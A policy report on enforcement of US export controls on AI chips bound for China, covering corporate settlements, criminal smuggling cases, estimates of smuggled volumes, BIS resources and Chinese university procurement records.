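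Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. The company had argued that assembly in Korea turned the machines into new products, applying a test that customs officers use to decide where a product comes from. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, BIS replied that this test is not in the EAR. The Justice Department closed its own investigation without action. The settlement also requires audits of the company's export compliance. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

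A company can lower its penalty by reporting its own violation before the government finds it, which is called voluntary self-disclosure. Since March 2026, a single corporate enforcement policy has applied across the Justice Department. Under this policy, a company that discloses a crime, cooperates, fixes the cause and gives up the proceeds may avoid prosecution (Erskine 2026, *DOJ Declines $70 Million Export Control Case*). Gonzalez and Kleiner (2026), two lawyers who advise companies on such decisions, think the policy may be more generous than the one it replaced.

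In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the German engineering group Bosch, its first such decision in a national security case under its department-wide corporate enforcement policy. Between 2020 and 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the US Entity List, without the licences that American law required. The products were foreign-made, but the foreign direct product controls covered them. According to the department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch's compliance staff were not equipped to give accurate advice on those controls, and the company missed several warnings from other firms. Bosch reported itself, disciplined employees and hired more compliance staff.

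| Company | Buyer | Value of sales | Amount paid | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | NUDT, through an alias | $45.3 million | More than $140 million | Agreed to plead guilty |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | About $126 million | About $252 million | Investigation closed |
| Bosch | Huawei | More than $70 million | $36.2 million fine, plus part of $11.4 million in profits | No prosecution after self-disclosure |

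Bosch paid well under the value of its sales, while Cadence paid about three times the value of its sales. Self-disclosure explains only part of this difference. Cadence employees also knew they were supplying a military university and hid it, whereas prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances at Bosch.

The Bosch figures also show why a large firm would usually rather comply. Its profit was about 16 per cent of the value of the sales. If the fine is twice that value, the expected fine equals the profit when the chance of detection is

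0.16 ÷ 2 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

Lost contracts and legal fees lower the figure further. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which means a profit of 50 to 100 per cent before costs. The same fine would deter a smuggler only if the chance of detection were at least 25 to 50 per cent and the government could collect the money.

Self-disclosure also suits organisations better than individuals. A company can discipline employees and rewrite its procedures, but the owner of a one-person shell company has nobody else to discipline. The policy protects the company rather than the people who ran the scheme.

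Smaller holders may also know less about the rules. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that government training and outreach slowed while penalties rose. BIS answered 35,516 enquiries by phone and email in the 2025 fiscal year, almost 5,000 more than the year before, but people have to suspect that a rule applies before they ask about it.

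### What BIS can check for itself

BIS is a small agency. Its total budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), written testimony by the agency's head, puts the enforcement unit at $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027.

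Some of the strain on BIS comes from a long-standing planning problem. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer to confirm that it is genuine or that it still has the goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, about 88 per cent of them carried out by officers stationed at embassies and consulates. Only 54 took place before shipment, when an official could still stop the goods from leaving.

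These checks cover every kind of product that BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips. The agency's criminal cases are just as broad. The first ten convictions listed for that year involve items such as firearms, drones, stolen vehicles and a grinding machine bound for Russia, but no AI chips.

Combined civil and criminal penalties have nevertheless risen, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large companies account for much of the increase. Cadence's $95 million penalty made up 88 per cent of the civil total for 2025. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the risk a small smuggler faces.

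### How many chips get through

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. CNAS estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist produced the estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. The spread of the totals gives the range.

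The simulation includes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and send some of them on to China. The estimates of how many fronts exist and how much each one orders are based mostly on press interviews with people in the trade.

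They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same ones. In 2023 the same researchers gave even a concerted smuggling effort only a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is eleven times that, which suggests how much such estimates depend on the reporting available at the time.

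Epoch AI's estimate covers both 2024 and 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it.

Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. The first uses indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

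A simplified version of the sum shows which input matters most. Two cases dominate the total. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had some 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of those went to China. With the midpoint for each and the smaller cases added, the total is about 191,000. If 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate and the public has learned of a quarter of all diversion, then

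191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

A detection rate of 10 per cent gives an estimate of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 per cent gives 191,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly all of the spread. The rate is an informed guess, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives its upper limit as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

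The second approach starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, as CNAS had done, and then added chips that bypass the open market. Neither the number of sellers nor their volume is well known, so the model uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. This approach gives a median estimate of 700,000.

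Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, which narrows the combined range. The bottom of that range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either estimate. Averaging is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but both rely on journalists, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range. The broad agreement with CNAS is also weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI modelled the market-side estimate on the CNAS work.

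Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, that would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate should not simply be added to the other figures, because the servers in that case also went through Southeast Asia and some may be counted twice. New cases keep appearing. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

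### Large schemes and small buyers

Neither estimate shows how much of the smuggling is done by large companies and how much by small buyers. CNAS models shell companies and cloud fronts separately, but its figure of 140,000 covers both. In Epoch AI's list of cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of the alleged total, while the small buyers include a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with sixty. However, the list does not establish the split for smuggling as a whole.

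The list contains only what somebody noticed, however. Suppose that investigators and journalists detect half of the diversion in schemes as large as those two, but only 5 per cent of the rest. Then

252,000 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 500,000 for the large schemes, and

30,000 ÷ 0.05 = 600,000 for everything else.

The smaller cases would then make up more than half of the total. These rates are hypothetical, and "everything else" still includes brokers who handled thousands of chips. But Epoch AI applies one overall detection rate to all cases, so its figures cannot rule out this split.

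Evidence from the Chinese market has a similar problem. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month. Those sellers could be the last link in a large scheme, such as one where a company diverts ten thousand chips through a hundred small shops. Neither estimate shows who ended up using the chips.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified some of these users from Chinese government records. Universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so this figure is a minimum. By comparison, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, though most of it may have stayed where it was supposed to.

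### Whether the controls still work

The argument that the controls work despite smuggling rests on China's share of total computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Together with the chips that Chinese customers hold legally, they would give China between 8 and 9 per cent, and even the top of Epoch AI's range would give it only about an eighth. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the controls had hampered China even though smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips.

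It is hard to know how much of China's shortage comes from the controls. Epoch AI attributes the Western lead mainly to China's inability to make enough AI chips of its own. That inability makes China more dependent on imports, so the controls have more effect. But the Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the US allows, so part of the shortage comes from China's own policy.

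Critics point out that buyers can easily find the chips. The business site Quartz calls the policy debate "largely academic" because of the black market, and reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the western deserts. Grunewald and Fist, who want stricter enforcement, found reports that smuggled chips arrived within weeks in 2024 and cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States. Only two of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

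Effective controls should make smuggled chips expensive. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price implies a substantial markup, while the reports that Grunewald and Fist cite imply a small one. These figures may differ because of their dates, the type of chip or the price used for comparison. A well-funded laboratory that needs only a few servers could afford even the higher price.

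The two sides are largely measuring different things. Controls that work through companies can plausibly limit China's total computing power, because building a data centre with 100,000 chips takes either a large supplier or many small ones. These controls are much worse at keeping chips from a particular university or military institute. Epoch AI's median is equivalent to more than 80,000 eight-H100 servers, and a laboratory that wants ten of those servers needs only one willing reseller.

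## Criminal cases against individuals and shell companies

Since 2025, American prosecutors have charged twelve people in four large cases with sending restricted AI chips to China, mostly through small companies that had little other business. At least three of the twelve had pleaded guilty by December 2026. The charges against the others are unproven allegations.

### Janford Realtor

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, LLC, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa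 on a student visa.

The indictment describes four exports. In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has a TPP of 4,992, so 400 of them have about the computing power of 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. Prosecutors have not explained how they discovered the scheme.

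All four defendants face charges of conspiracy, illegal export, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Ho faces the most counts, including nine of money laundering. Each export or laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, and each smuggling count up to 10. In December 2026 a Tampa man who had used the fake property office pleaded guilty to federal export violations (Axelbank, 2026, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*).

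An estate agency ordering data-centre chips should obviously make a seller suspicious, and Ho may have realised this. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that he tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025. But such a warning sign only helps if the seller is honest, and prosecutors allege that Raymond, the supplier, was part of the conspiracy.

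### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

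Hao Global could place such large orders because the buyers paid for them. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo. When Lenovo's compliance staff asked who would use them, he gave false answers. For his first order, worth $10.8 million, he named an American user when the real buyer was in Shenzhen. For a later order worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand.

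The court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part. Lenovo describes the transaction as a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. Lenovo needed no licence to deliver chips to a buyer in the United States, so no government official reviewed the sale. Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo is whether it should have checked more thoroughly. Lenovo could have asked how a company with almost no assets was paying for $160 million of chips.

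The first order reached Hong Kong, but BIS agents detained part of the second in Atlanta in February 2025. In May, agents "received information" about more chips in a New Jersey warehouse. It is unclear who told them. BIS sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled bank account. When they came to collect the chips, agents detained the goods again.

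The Justice Department's figure of $160 million for Hao Global's chip exports includes attempted exports, so the chips that arrived were worth less. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports the full amount as sales to Chinese businesses. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the wider investigation.

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. They charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate export law. Gong allegedly directed workers who disguised the chips, and Yuan allegedly helped to organise the chips' inspection and prepare a false story for the authorities. Both had pleaded not guilty by early 2026.

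The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, on the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Many of the chips Hsu had ordered were H200s, but Trump's announcement did not make his exports legal. They required a licence when he made them and would still require one under the January 2026 policy.

### Earthmade Computer

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California's San Gabriel Valley, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He faces three counts, including conspiracy to violate the export control statute. According to the Justice Department, an FBI official said that Lui allegedly sold the hardware to the Chinese government. If so, the buyer was a non-corporate holder that an American court cannot fine.

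Prosecutors accuse Lui of using false paperwork and shipping through other countries. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) names them as Malaysia and Singapore. Dennis reports that about $176 million allegedly moved through wire payments. The Justice Department has not said how the investigation began, and Lui has not been convicted.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

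The largest case concerns people connected with Supermicro, the American server builder. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they used false documents and a pass-through company to hide that the servers were going to China. Inspectors allegedly saw replicas, which someone who only counted machines could have mistaken for the real servers. According to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), by ChinaTechNews, these were non-working copies that stayed behind for checks after the originals had left.

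Dennis explains that the $2.5 billion in the case is the value of the servers sold to the pass-through company in Southeast Asia. News reports often treat all of it as smuggled hardware, but prosecutors specifically trace at least $510 million, about a fifth, to China. More may have reached China, but Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers did, which is well above that minimum.

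On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy counts: violating export law, smuggling goods and defrauding the United States (Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026)).

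According to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, the indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate lists the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips, its two largest items, as separate cases. If some of the servers in the indictment went to Megaspeed, Epoch AI may have counted the same chips twice.

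Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a plea agreement, and his sentencing is expected in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His four counts include obstruction of justice, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Neither Megaspeed nor Supermicro is a defendant, and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

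As in the Cadence case, the alleged wrongdoing in Liaw's case involved senior people at a large firm with a compliance department. But the penalties in the Cadence case fell on the company, while the Supermicro defendants are individuals who could go to prison.

### Chips carried by hand

A traveller can carry a few chips without a front company or a freight forwarder. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a 26-year-old Chinese student who flew home from Singapore with six advanced Nvidia chips in his luggage. An acquaintance had asked him to take them, and he said he received $100 for each. At the H100's release price, the six chips would have cost about $204,000, and his fee was about 0.3 per cent of that.

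Small businesses ship larger quantities. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small company, ALX Solutions, with exporting chips to China without a licence. The goods allegedly included H100s and RTX 4090 gaming cards, and investigators linked the company to more than 20 shipments.

The table compares the computing power in the student's luggage with that in the four large cases. The last two figures are rough conversions from dollars, using the price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's analysis of the Supermicro case.

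| Case | Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Student from Singapore | 6 chips | 2 to 6, depending on the model |
| Janford Realtor, completed exports | 400 A100s | About 126 |
| Hao Global, including attempts | About 7,000 H100s and H200s | About 7,000 |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million in servers | About 17,000 |
| Supermicro, minimum diverted to China | $510 million in servers | About 29,000 |

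Travellers carrying six H100s each would need about 4,800 trips to match the minimum diversion in the Supermicro case. They can carry only individual cards, because a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Companies training the largest models need thousands of these servers with fast links between them, so hand-carrying is a poor way to supply these companies.

Carrying chips by hand is a much better way to supply a laboratory than a large cluster. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in seven months of Chinese university and research purchases, and ten travellers with six chips each could have carried them all. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Hao Global's could not supply a cluster of 100,000 chips, but could supply research institutions or military users that run simulations on smaller systems.

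### Cases nobody detects

Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, said he would be naive to think the Janford case was isolated, according to FOX 13. Grunewald believes that many people smuggle chips opportunistically, for example when the owner of an ordinary trading company notices how profitable the chips are. Neither has a way to count smugglers whom investigators never found.

The prosecuted cases are also unlikely to be typical of the rest. Suppose that each shipment has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the people behind it, independently of the others. The chance that a scheme with n shipments comes to light is

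1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each shipment had a 2 per cent chance of leading to prosecution, a smuggler's chance of being prosecuted would be 2 per cent after one trip, 33 per cent after 20 shipments and 64 per cent after 50. The 2 per cent is hypothetical, but any constant chance per shipment would make persistent smugglers more likely to appear in court records than people who smuggle once. The lack of prosecuted travellers is therefore weak evidence that few people carry chips by hand.

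The record is also skewed toward people in the United States. American authorities have caught ten of the twelve people in the four large cases, and all ten were in the country. A similar group working entirely in Malaysia and China would be harder to investigate and arrest, so prosecutors might never announce a case. Most of the defendants allegedly bought, financed or moved the chips, so their prosecutions reveal little about who eventually used them.

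### Prosecutions under other countries' laws

Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. In February 2025, after an investigation that began with an anonymous tip, they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The case involved about $390 million in transactions. One of the men allegedly told a supplier that the user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

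The offence is fraud by false representation under Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendants lied to the supplier, but not that the chips reached China or that an American licence was necessary. A seller's routine questions about the end user are therefore useful even when the buyer answers falsely, because a signed lie can be the basis of a prosecution in a country that does not enforce American export law.

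Singapore's authorities have also detained Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, according to Oreskovic.

Taiwan's own Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and sending them to restricted areas without one can bring up to five years in prison. Whether shipping an AI server to China is a crime or brings only an administrative fine depends on the item and the destination. Making false entries in business documents is a separate offense under Taiwan's Criminal Code, so prosecutors there, like those in Singapore, can build a case on the paperwork. Local law matters more in Taiwan than in most places because Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States.

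### Punishing people who cannot pay

Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain from the offence, but neither has much effect on an empty shell company. The government therefore has to rely on penalties that do not depend on how much money the company has.

Arrest is the most direct method. It works against people who live in the United States or visit it. Yuan, for example, lives in Ontario, but agents arrested him in Virginia. A suspect who stays abroad must be extradited, which generally requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have extradition treaties with the United States. China has none, and the arrangement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. Shao can probably avoid trial by staying in China, although the charges make travel risky.

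Forfeiture lets the government take the goods and the proceeds of a crime. Prosecutors in the Janford case are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s from one of the failed exports. After a conviction, a court can order forfeiture as part of the sentence. The government can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, where it only has to show that the property was more likely than not linked to the crime.

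Seizure can deter a smuggler who has paid for the chips. Let m be the profit on a successful delivery as a share of the purchase price, and s the chance of seizure. Leaving aside prison and other costs, the smuggler breaks even when

(1 − s) × m = s, or s = m ÷ (1 + m).

Epoch AI reports markups of 50% to 100%, so the authorities would have to seize between a third and a half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. If the customer pays in advance, as Hao Global's customers at least partly did, the customer bears the loss and the shell company's owner risks much less. Forfeiture then works mainly by making Chinese buyers less willing to pay in advance.

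BIS can deny export privileges to a convicted person for up to ten years. Before any conviction, it can issue a renewable temporary order lasting up to 180 days. These orders also forbid other people to supply the person with goods covered by the EAR, and BIS can extend them to companies the person owns or controls. If an order names only a shell company, the owner can easily escape it by registering another. Naming the owner makes this harder, but a seller still has to discover who is behind the new company.

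Prison requires a criminal conviction, and to convict someone of an export violation, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. In the Cadence case, they had years of corporate email as evidence. For individuals, they have used false statements to suppliers, undercover work and private messages. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) reports that in another investigation, one suspect warned another not to mention China in their texts because it could attract the government's attention. Such a message is strong evidence that the sender knew the plan was illegal.

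Someone who works alone may leave no such messages. Most defendants in the four cases faced at least one conspiracy charge, which requires an agreement between at least two people. American courts have generally held that a sole owner cannot conspire with his own company. To convict someone who works alone, prosecutors therefore need to find a buyer, supplier or courier who knew about the plan, or prove the export offence itself.

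The student with six chips in his luggage would be harder still to convict. He had not signed a false statement to a supplier or set up a front company, and he could say he was doing a favour for an acquaintance. BIS could seek a civil penalty without proving that he knew the rules, and for chips worth $204,000 the maximum would be about $408,000. But it would have to identify him and then collect the money from someone who earned $600 from the trip and lives outside the United States.

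## Universities as buyers and as defendants

Universities leave much more paperwork than couriers who smuggle chips in their luggage. Public universities in China post many of their purchases online, and reporters have found restricted Nvidia chips among them. American universities keep export records that BIS can demand, and several have reported their own violations. The United States can punish only the American universities, and none of the best-known cases against them involves an AI chip.

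### One blacklisted university's purchases

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, China, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of elite universities that work closely with China's armed forces. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001 over its alleged role in missile proliferation, and since 2019 has had a policy of refusing most licences to supply it.

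In October 2026 the university bought two H200s anyway. Reuters found the purchase in a record on the university's website (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). The management school paid 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, to Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a company for which Reuters could find no contact details. The January 2026 policy that allows some H200 sales to China doesn't cover this purchase, because the policy left the Entity List restrictions in place.

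The university rented far more chips than it bought. It signed five rental contracts with Chinese companies in 2026. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each. The school wanted to use them to fine-tune AI models and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In April another institute paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. The university also rented eight A100s and eight A800s. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to satisfy the 2022 rules.

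If the larger January contract covered one server running around the clock for 213 days, the price of each chip-hour was

441,700 ÷ (8 × 24 × 213) ≈ 10.8 yuan, or about $1.50.

At the price the management school paid, eight H200s would cost about 3.5 million yuan, roughly eight times the seven months' rent, so renting is much cheaper for a short project. Several blacklisted customers can also rent the same server in turn, so a count of chips bought understates how many institutions use them. The records contain little information about where the rented servers were. Even if they were outside China, 24 A100s are far below the threshold of the November 2026 rule on remote access, which is about 760 H100s.

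### How reporters found the records

Chinese public bodies often publish a tender, which invites suppliers to bid, and later an award notice that names the winner, the goods and the price. Anyone can search public databases of these notices for a chip's name.

Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of procurement documents for Reuters in *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (2024). A dozen showed that ten Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after BIS widened its controls. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two universities, a state-run aviation research centre and the Hubei Earthquake Administration. Eleven little-known Chinese retailers sold them the chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, in orders worth between about $10,000 and $259,000.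 In August 2024 the New York Times published the results of a C4ADS search of more than 100,000 procurement documents, which identified 12 state-affiliated buyers, some of them on the Entity List.

In March 2026 Baptista reported that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips over the previous year, and that two more had tried to. Beihang University in Beijing obtained a workstation with four A100s, and Harbin Institute of Technology obtained a system with eight. Both universities are among the Seven Sons and are on the Entity List.

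A few months later, Bloomberg identified at least seven universities with military ties seeking H200s, and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips, in records going back to 2011. The earliest request for H200s dated from June 2025, six months before President Trump said Nvidia could sell them to China.

In November 2026, Reuters reported on Northwestern Polytechnical and other buyers, using 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. CNN then reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical appear in several of the reviews, so adding the counts together would count some buyers twice.

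The table shows the purchases for which the November Reuters report gives prices. The dollar figures use the exchange rate from that report's account of the H200 sale.

| Buyer | Chips | Price in yuan | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 | $61,500 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | $36,100 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100 in a server | 355,000 | $49,900 with the server |
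| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | $12,100 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 | $17,200 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 | $11,400 |

Shenzhen University paid only about 6 per cent more for each H100 than the chip's 2022 release price. That looks closer to the small markups Grunewald and Fist found in press reports than to Epoch AI's higher figure. But the H100 was four years old by the time of the purchase and the university's chips may have been second-hand, so buyers elsewhere could have paid much less. An ordinary department's equipment budget could still cover the price the university paid.

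### What an award notice proves

Buying or selling these chips is legal in China, so a university has no reason to hide the purchase from its own government. The records are therefore credible evidence that universities want the chips and that retailers offer them, but weaker evidence of what arrived.

A tender shows only that an institution wanted to buy something. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) cites a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to operate a container terminal by remote control. The university had not yet chosen a supplier. An award notice is stronger evidence, because Chinese law requires the purchasing agency to check that the winning bidder can fulfil the order before announcing the result. Delivery is then likely, though the supplier can still fail to deliver or deliver something else.

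Neither kind of document shows how a chip reached China. Nvidia could sell A100s there without a licence until 2022, and A800s until late 2023. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* notes that the A100 servers in the March 2026 report may therefore have been shipped legally. Nvidia made the same argument about the 2024 tenders, and said their chips were a "negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales. Supermicro said the servers were older or general-purpose models that were available in China before the controls, and that it did not know the winning suppliers as customers. Dell said it had found no evidence of shipping the chips to the buyers Reuters named.

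The H200 is different because Nvidia began shipping it in 2024, after the controls were in place, so no old stock of it could exist in China. Northwestern Polytechnical's two chips must have been smuggled in or imported under a licence issued for somebody else, unless the seller never delivered them. Smuggling was already under way in December 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025) examined more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found H200s on the Chinese grey market.

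The EAR continue to apply to a chip after it lawfully enters China, so a retailer there needs a licence for an in-country transfer to a listed university. Whoever sold Beihang its A100s in 2026 therefore probably broke American law, regardless of when the chips entered China. This matters little in practice because, if the stock was old, the manufacturer and the original exporter did nothing wrong, and the retailer that did is in China.

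### What small orders are good for

C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips in contracts signed over about six and a half months, a tiny number compared with the smuggling trade. Even if the contracts captured only one university purchase in a hundred, the true figure would be 5,600 chips, less than one per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025.

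The real total is certainly higher than 56. Baptista and colleagues note that the public databases cover only a fraction of purchases by China's state entities. C4ADS found that restricted chips are often part of large orders with many products and vendors, which makes them harder to spot. Chinese institutions could stop naming chips in these notices if American enforcement agencies began to act on them.

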